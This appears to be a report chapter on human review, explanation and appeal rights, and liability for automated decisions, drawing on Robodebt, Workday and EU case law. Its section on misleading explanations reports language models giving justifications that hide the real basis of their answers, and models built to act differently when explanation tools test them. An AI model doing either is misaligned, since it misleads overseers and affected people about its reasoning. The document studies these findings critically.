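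The MASAI trial is the best evidence for giving human reviewers only some of the work, although at least one radiologist still read every examination. An organisation that lets some outputs take effect without review goes further than the trial did, and those decisions still count as automated in law. It can select cases for review by how uncertain the system is and how much harm a mistake would do, and add a random sample of the rest to catch errors the system made with high confidence.

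None of these studies establishes how many cases a reviewer can handle in a day, so an organisation has to measure how long a proper check takes. If reading the evidence takes 12 minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for five hours a day, she can review 25 cases. If the system sends her 200 a day, she has 90 seconds for each. The organisation then needs eight reviewers or a threshold that flags fewer people, and it should work this out before buying the system.

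## Notice, explanation and appeal for the person affected

If an AI system makes an error and nobody reviews the output, or the reviewer misses the error, the affected person has to raise it herself. To have it fixed, she needs notice that an AI system was involved, an explanation of the result, correction of any wrong data, and reconsideration of the decision. Laws grant these four rights separately, and some laws leave out one or two, although people often group them together as a "right to appeal".

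### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan and the bank refuses within seconds because her credit file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. If the bank never mentions its scoring system, she may assume that a loan officer disliked her freelance work and not challenge the refusal. If she gets notice but no explanation, she can complain, but she has to guess which fact to dispute. Once she learns that an unpaid debt lowered her score, she can spot the mistake and have the credit agency correct her file. The correction does not reopen her application, so she still needs the bank to reconsider. If the bank does so before the agency corrects the file, it will probably refuse again.

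She does not always need all four. If the debt were hers but she had withheld payment because the washing machine never worked, the data would be accurate, and she could go straight from the explanation to asking for reconsideration.

### What each law grants

| Law | Notice | Explanation | Correction | Reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | Solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions | Any personal data | Most solely automated decisions |
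| EU AI Act | Annex III systems that help decide about people | Most of the same systems, if the effect is serious | No | No |
| UK GDPR | Solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions | Any personal data | Solely automated decisions |
| US federal credit law | No | Main reasons for a refusal | Credit reports | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Before use | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | Facts, not scores | Where commercially reasonable |

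Under the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a significant decision that an automated system made alone. A bank can avoid that duty if its loan officers take a real part in every refusal. The AI Act partly closes this gap. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when a system is used in decisions about them, even if it only assists. Article 86 gives people the right to have the deployer explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, July 2026 wording). This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it does not apply to critical infrastructure systems.

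The Dutch research programme AlgoSoc argues in a commentary that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems right for fully automated refusals, since Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The argument is less convincing for the many decisions that a person signs after reading a score. A bigger weakness is that the AI Act gives the borrower no right to have anything corrected or reconsidered. The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively, but people will have to rely on other laws for the challenge itself.

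Article 86 also has no practical effect yet. The European Commission explained in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply, so nobody has to provide the explanation the article requires. Those rules will apply to the listed uses in December 2027.

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added, requires British organisations to give people information about each significant automated decision without being asked, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In its draft guidance, the ICO expects organisations to answer any challenge within a month, or three months if the case is complex. The law firm Slaughter and May says a general privacy notice is not enough, because the information has to concern the actual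 outcome. The ICO's review of recruitment tools found that employers did not consistently make sure candidates could challenge decisions, according to Mondaq's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally respond within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. Neither law requires the lender to mention AI or to look at the application again.

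Colorado's new law covers all four rights. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the explanation after an adverse outcome must cover both the decision and the system's role in it. An adverse outcome can be a refusal or a loan on much worse terms. People can correct factual errors but not the system's opinions, predictions or scores. They cannot sue under this law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, who must usually first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

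The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October that keep the start date of 1 January 2027. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around. Under that approach, an ordinary careless breach affecting a refused borrower may bring no consequences in the early months.

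### Main factors and counterfactuals

Suppose the bank requires 600 points and the woman scored 560. The debt that isn't hers lowered her score by 60 points, and a high credit-card balance lowered it by 20. Each €1,000 of yearly income above her current €24,000 would have added 5 points.

The American approach, a list of the main factors, would include the unpaid debt, her income and the card balance, which is enough for her to find the error. But the list does not show how much each factor matters, so she might spend a year paying off the card, reach 580 points and be refused again.

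A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have altered the result. "With an income of €32,000 you would have been accepted" is true, since the extra €8,000 adds the 40 points she lacked. "Without the unpaid debt you would have been accepted" is also true. If the bank sends her only the explanation about income, she won't learn about the error from it.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals as a legal tool in 2017, partly because a company can produce them without revealing its model. The method searches for altered data x′ as close as possible to the person's real data x that would still reach the threshold *t*:

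minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ t

Here f is the scoring model and d measures the distance between the two sets of data. Choosing d means deciding whether €8,000 more income is a smaller change than one debt fewer, which is a matter of judgment. The result also describes a past decision and does not guarantee the outcome of the next one. If the woman changes jobs to raise her income, she may lose points for being new in the job, and the bank may have raised its threshold in the meantime.

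The two forms work best together. For a loan decision, the ICO suggests telling the applicant which data the system processed, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The bank should also say where each item came from, because the applicant must dispute an incorrect debt with the credit agency. It should give at least one counterfactual for each factor that the applicant could dispute or change, and explain how to contest the decision. More technical detail would not help the applicant, and the ICO's *What rights do people have?*, another part of the draft guidance, advises against complex explanations of how algorithms or code work.

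### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

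An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not a sufficient explanation. A second court then appointed an expert to help work out what the agency should hand over. He wanted CK to have her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice required the agency to explain more than it had, but in less mathematical detail than the expert had wanted. CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Sending her a formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Nor could the agency refuse to explain because the system was complex. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The agency also had to explain the difference between the score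 it had sent her and the one that led to her being refused the contract. The court linked these duties to appeal rights, reasoning that people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected any such general rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

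This is a sensible compromise, since the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy and competitors do not get the formula. But CK may have to trust an official's word about material she cannot read, and the official needs enough expertise to check that material. The process is also slow, and more than five years passed between the first ruling in her favour and the case's return to Vienna.

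### Explanations that mislead

CK's first explanation apparently did not match the calculation. This can happen unintentionally, because many tools explain a complex model by fitting a simpler one to its behaviour, and the two may differ on the case in question. Developers can also cause a mismatch deliberately. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that decided by race when given real people's data but ignored race on the artificial cases that two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, use to test a model. The tools then attributed the decisions to harmless features.

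Language models produce fluent reasons that may have little to do with their answers. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by arranging the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always the first option. The models began to favour the first option and justified it with other arguments, hardly ever mentioning the pattern. A bank should therefore not ask a chatbot to explain a refusal. It can check whether a change to the application would have altered the decision by running the changed application through the system that made the decision, which takes seconds.

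Accurate explanations can help people game a system. If the woman learns that her card balance counts, she could move it to a lender that does not report to the agency, which would raise her score without making her more likely to repay. The danger is greater for a fraud filter, because fraudsters could use a list of warning signs to avoid detection, and this is a reason to withhold some details of fraud controls. Gaming is a weak reason to withhold explanations from loan applicants, because American lenders have disclosed the main reasons for their decisions for decades, and much of what applicants do in response, such as paying off debts, reduces the risk that they will default.

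### Robodebt

All these rights are based on the assumption that the organisation has some evidence for its decision. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government claimed debts from welfare recipients without proper evidence and left them to disprove the claims.

Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. From 2015, the government compared the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't seem to match, it divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. She would therefore appear to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work.

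Before Robodebt, officials had used such mismatches as a reason to investigate, often by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find them, the department used the average and demanded repayment. The department sent up to 20,000 letters a week, about as many as it had previously handled in a year.

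Under Robodebt, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023, a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no legal basis, and that the cabinet did not know this when it approved the scheme. The commission heard from the mothers of young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt claims. By the commission's figures, Robodebt cost about A$565 million more than it saved.

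The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and later refunded the money. A class action brought A$112 million in compensation in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Robodebt averaged people's income with a fixed formula rather than machine learning. The AI Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a formula written by officials would normally fall outside it, and the Article 86 right to an explanation would not apply. Davis Wright Tremaine reads Colorado's law as also excluding a broad range of tools that don't use machine learning. The GDPR is broader because it refers to "automated processing", whatever the technique. The UK law uses similar words, but the ICO's exclusion for fixed rules set by a person might apply to averaging, even though averaging also reaches a conclusion about someone's income.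 The ICO's final guidance should settle this, because otherwise a person could have fewer rights against a crude formula than against a carefully tested model. Legislators have good reason not to regulate every spreadsheet, but they can avoid that by covering only decisions with serious effects, as data protection law does.

### How many people appeal, and how many win

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, where insurers must report denials and appeals. They cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved. According to the health research organisation KFF, insurers in the private Medicare Advantage plans for older people wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. In the marketplace plans sold under the Affordable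 Care Act, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

About four in five appeals in Medicare Advantage succeeded, but the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. Still, successful appeals reversed about one refusal in ten (0.117 × 0.817 = 9.6%), and nobody knows how many of the 88% that were not appealed would have been reversed too.

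People use correction rights more when someone helps them. In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission guided 1,001 people through their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit, and 13% got a different score after disputing it. Few borrowers check their reports that thoroughly, which suggests many wrong refusals go unchallenged because the applicant never learns of the error.

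### Whether one person's appeal helps anyone else

Critics argue that individual rights, such as the right to appeal, do not fix the underlying fault. Suppose a lender's model underrates part-time workers and wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 of them. At the appeal and success rates seen in Medicare Advantage, 117 would appeal and about 96 would win. The other 904 would still have no loan, and the model would be unchanged. Appeals can even widen a gap between groups. If 20% of wrongly refused graduates appeal but only 5% of other wrongly refused applicants do, and both groups win at the same rate, graduates will have the error corrected four times as often.

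Robodebt supports the critics. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled repeatedly that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the scheme continued for more than two years. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left her little to sue over. The government did not concede that averaging was unlawful until a second test case, brought by Deanna Amato. Before that, it could settle with the few people who challenged their debts while it kept collecting from everyone else.

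But an individual's case also ended the practice, and CK's dispute over €10 a month changed the law in 27 countries. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the court's interpretation binds other national courts facing a similar issue. Whether an appeal helps others depends on what happens after it succeeds. A regulator can require an organisation to look for similar cases and reopen them. The ICO's draft goes part of the way by advising organisations to monitor review outcomes, because frequent reversals may indicate a fault in the system.

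Someone also has to look for problems that nobody appeals against. The royal commission recommended letting independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated government decisions, and giving a public body the power to audit them. In the EU, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act will be able to complain to a national authority, which can examine the whole system. But a year after the deadline, several member states had still not appointed all of these authorities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

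## Who answers for the system: vendors, deployers and professionals

A person who proves that an AI system harmed her must still establish who is responsible for putting it right. Suppose a hospital buys triage software that underrates heart attacks in women. A nurse accepts a low score, and the patient dies. The provider (or vendor) built the faulty software, the hospital chose and configured it, and the nurse signed the triage form. All three may have to answer for the death, but in different ways.

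Legal liability means having to compensate the person harmed. A regulatory duty is owed to a public authority, which can impose a fine even if nobody was harmed. Professional responsibility is a licensed person's duty to follow the rules of her profession, and she can lose her licence for breaking them.

| | Legal liability | Regulatory duty | Professional responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | For a defective product and, in some cases, for discrimination | Test and document the system, report serious incidents | Usually none |
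| Deployer | For its own negligence and usually for its employees' | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor | None of its own, though accreditation bodies set standards |
| Person who signs | For her own negligence, though her employer usually pays | Little under AI laws | Use her own judgment and check the output |

### The division in EU law

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, have the system assessed before sale, and correct or withdraw it if it turns out not to comply. The deployer's duties concern how its staff use the system. Either can be fined for breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

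A deployer that substantially modifies, rebrands or repurposes a system takes over the provider's duties. The original vendor is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. A modification is "substantial" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. A hospital that adjusts an alert threshold within the range given in the manual therefore remains a deployer. If it retrains the model on its own patients' data and the vendor had not planned for that, it probably becomes the provider.

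As an awkward side effect of this rule, a bank that finds ethnic bias in a purchased credit model and retrains the model to remove it may take on all the provider's duties, while a bank that never looks for bias does not. It is safer for the first bank to report the bias and have the vendor fix it, though this may take longer.

The Act does not give the patient's family or a rejected applicant a right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will allow some claims for products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the family would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the death, but not that the vendor was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The directive covers death,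 injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a refused job or loan. People refused a job or loan have to rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on negligence.

### Relative fault in Colorado

Colorado's new law divides the duties in a similar way. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, developers must describe a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and categories of training data, and tell deployers about material updates. Developers and deployers must both keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

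When a decision influenced by an AI system breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, the Colorado General Assembly also requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 30% at fault for a biased model and the employer 70% at fault for ignoring warnings about it, the developer owes $30,000 and the employer owes $70,000. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may lose the $30,000, because the law does not make either company pay the other's share unless existing law already does.

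A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. An employer that uses a scheduling tool to choose whom to dismiss would normally face the claim alone. This gives developers a reason to describe the permitted uses narrowly, but a narrow description in the manual does not protect them from claims over broader uses they advertised.

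Software contracts often require the customer to cover the vendor's legal costs and damages. Colorado voids these indemnity clauses when they protect a company from liability for its own part in unlawful discrimination. Without this rule, a large vendor could pass its 30% share of the liability on to every small employer that needed its product, and would lose little by leaving the model biased. The rule exempts a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system for a different purpose. Companies may still insure themselves, so the ban keeps the cost with the company at fault only to the extent that insurers charge more for riskier systems.

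Neither company can defend itself by saying that the AI made the decision. Complying with the new law also does not excuse breaking any other law. The rules on fault apply only to claims under Colorado law. For federal claims, the most important test of a vendor's liability is a case in California.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from the company Workday and that employers rejected him every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

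Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer, but the federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional function, such as rejecting candidates, to its software. A spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent of an employer who used the program to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

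Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges without the employers' knowledge but with the vendor's. Workday's lawyer conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for that discrimination. Lin dismissed two other parts of the case because Workday did not find candidates for employers, and so was not an "employment agency", and because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate.

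In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim, going back to September 2020. Employers had given Workday's recommendations different weight, but whether the system disadvantaged older people was a question common to the whole group. Strydom (2026) points out in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that the group includes only people whose applications went through AI features that an employer had switched on. Someone rejected under the employer's own criteria is in the same position as the applicant filtered out by the spreadsheet.

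The plaintiffs later added claims under California law. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed these to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also held that Workday's liability under that law would depend on its own conduct, regardless of whether its customers are liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that on 6 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants, as well as employees, can sue over age-related disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the opposite, so the question is likely to come up again.

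The plaintiffs have had much less success in obtaining evidence. On 29 May the court let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the test results to give legal advice. In July, in the latest ruling reported so far, the court also found that Workday does not possess its customers' applicant data, which is held in separate accounts that Workday may not freely open. Strydom concludes that an employer cannot rely on the vendor's tests to defend its own hiring and needs its own evidence.

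On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse a wider class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the group, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

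That last comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nearly every unsuccessful applicant gets a rejection or silence. Only rejection rates by age could show whether older people fared worse where the AI was on, and the plaintiffs do not have them. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday's position resembles that of the German credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that lenders made the decisions. Both courts looked at what the software did in practice. A vendor's liability as an agent therefore depends partly on how its customers use the software. An employer that considers every candidate properly has delegated less than one that never looks below the top of the list. Employers remain liable for their own hiring in either case.

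### Lawyers and invented citations

Vendors play little part in disputes over lawyers who use chatbots. The American Bar Association set out what it expects of these lawyers in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which interprets its model rules of conduct. The opinion does not bind the state authorities that discipline lawyers, but most of them have adopted rules based on the model rules.

Under the opinion, a competent lawyer must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, and check its output as much as the task requires. She may need to check little if she uses a tool to suggest ideas for a meeting, but she must check every authority she cites to a court. To protect confidentiality, she needs the client's informed consent before she enters the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough to obtain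 that consent. Managing lawyers must set a clear policy, train their staff and supervise how staff use the tools.

Courts more directly enforce the duty to check. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made reasonable inquiries into the law it relies on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented six court decisions. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had not read the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

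Later sanctions have been harsher. In *Johnson v. Dunn* in July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One was a practice leader whose name was on the motions but who had not checked the citations. The judge did not sanction their firm, which had warned its lawyers about the risk.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It passed 500 cases in November 2025, when it was growing by several a day. Even at three a day, the total would now be above 1,500. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence that could be taken away.

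### Doctors and the standard of care

A lawyer can check in minutes whether a citation exists, but a doctor often has to act before anyone can know whether the AI was right. Medical negligence law compares her with a reasonably competent colleague in the same situation, and using AI does not change that test. She can be negligent for following a bad recommendation or for ignoring a good one. In most American states, the maker of a drug or device meets its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is then responsible for applying the warning to the patient.

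Using an AI may increase the blame a clinician faces. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults in 2025 to act as jurors in an invented lawsuit against a radiologist. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed without using AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. Telling the jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the difference. This matters for systems such as the sepsis alarm, where staff must dismiss dozens of false alerts for each true one, but a jury hears about the true alert they dismissed.

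Hospitals can share the responsibility by choosing and checking their systems properly. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American health-care organisations, published guidance on this in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and research group. It asks hospitals to:

- set up formal governance of AI, with named people in charge
- protect patients' data and tell patients about AI where appropriate
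- find out how the vendor tested the system and for which patients, and assess the risk of bias locally
- monitor performance after launch
- report errors confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them
- train staff in each tool's limits

The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose accreditation for ignoring it. It may still influence lawsuits, because a patient's lawyer can present it as a description of what a careful hospital does. A doctor can also use it to show that her hospital gave her a tool nobody had tested there.

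### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long separated the people who build a model from the people who judge it. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US bank supervisors asked for "effective challenge" from knowledgeable people who had not developed the model. These validators examined whether the model's design made sense, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with outcomes. They also needed the right incentives and enough influence to get a model changed. Meaningful human review requires similar conditions, but it covers one borrower's case instead of the whole model.

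On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other main federal bank supervisors. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), explains the changes in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and models bought from vendors, but the supervisors expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Banks had treated SR 11-7 as close to compulsory because examiners could fault them for falling short.

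The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that reads their bank statements and recommends refusals, although the language model is harder to validate. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to work out the risks for themselves, and that standard insurance policies have significant gaps in their cover for generative AI. In April the supervisors planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of such systems. Lending law still applies to every refusal, whichever kind of model recommended it.

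### Impact assessments and management standards

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, even if they use a CV ranker that the Act treats as high-risk.

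The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they could suffer. It must also state who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the supervisory authority. If the deployer has already done a data protection impact assessment, it can build on that work.

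In May 2026 the European Commission's research department issued a method for such assessments, written by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to undo. Assessors may not average the ratings across rights. If a city's fraud filter posed a very high risk to equal treatment and a low risk to three other rights, an average would make it look acceptable.

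Mantelero also finds in his note that data protection assessments pay little attention to other rights in practice. But he wrote it for researchers applying for EU funding and states that it is not official guidance. It is also not the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must prepare for deployers under Article 27. Deployers' duty under that article begins only in December 2027.

The best-known American tool is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups the work into four functions: "govern" (assign responsibility), "map" (identify the setting and who could be harmed), "measure" (test) and "manage" (act on the results). It is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some legal protection to companies that substantially comply with it and find and fix their own violations.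 Colorado's 2024 law offered a similar defence, but the state's new law does not.

An advantage of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is that an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. The auditor checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not how accurate or fair any one product is, so a certified company could still sell a biased model, and buyers still have to ask for test results.

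European harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect. Once the European Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the matching part of the Act. As of October 2026, only the quality-management standard has been published. It can support a claim that a provider is well organised, but the standards on accuracy, data and human oversight, which matter most directly to the people affected, are still in preparation.

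### When the reviewer takes the blame

All these documents name someone as responsible, and that person may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame and so protecting the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. On this view, requiring a signature can make matters worse, because the person who signs can be blamed for an error but has no more power to prevent it.

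In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during self-driving and had cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down and braked too late.

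Federal accident investigators found that the probable cause was the inattention of Uber's driver, Vasquez, who was distracted by her phone. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

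The criminal case fits Elish's description closely. Vasquez, the only person convicted, had not designed the software, disabled the brakes or removed her colleague. But she did have some control, since watching the road was her whole job and she could have done it better. Uber also bore some of the consequences, reaching a settlement with members of Herzberg's family. Organisations have faced civil claims in other cases too. Patients sued Cigna over its 1.2-second reviews, not the doctors who signed the denials, and Mobley sued Workday. Colorado divides fault between developers and deployers, and the AI Act's fines also fall mainly on organisations. Individuals are most exposed to criminal charges, professional discipline and dismissal.

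Whether the blame is fair depends on the time, information and authority the person had. LoDuca could have looked up six cases in an hour, so it was reasonable to fine him. A nurse with 90 seconds per patient and no access to test results could not have discovered that the software underrates heart attacks in women. Before disciplining her, an employer or licensing board should find out how many cases she had to review that day, what the screen showed her, and what happened to colleagues who overrode the score.
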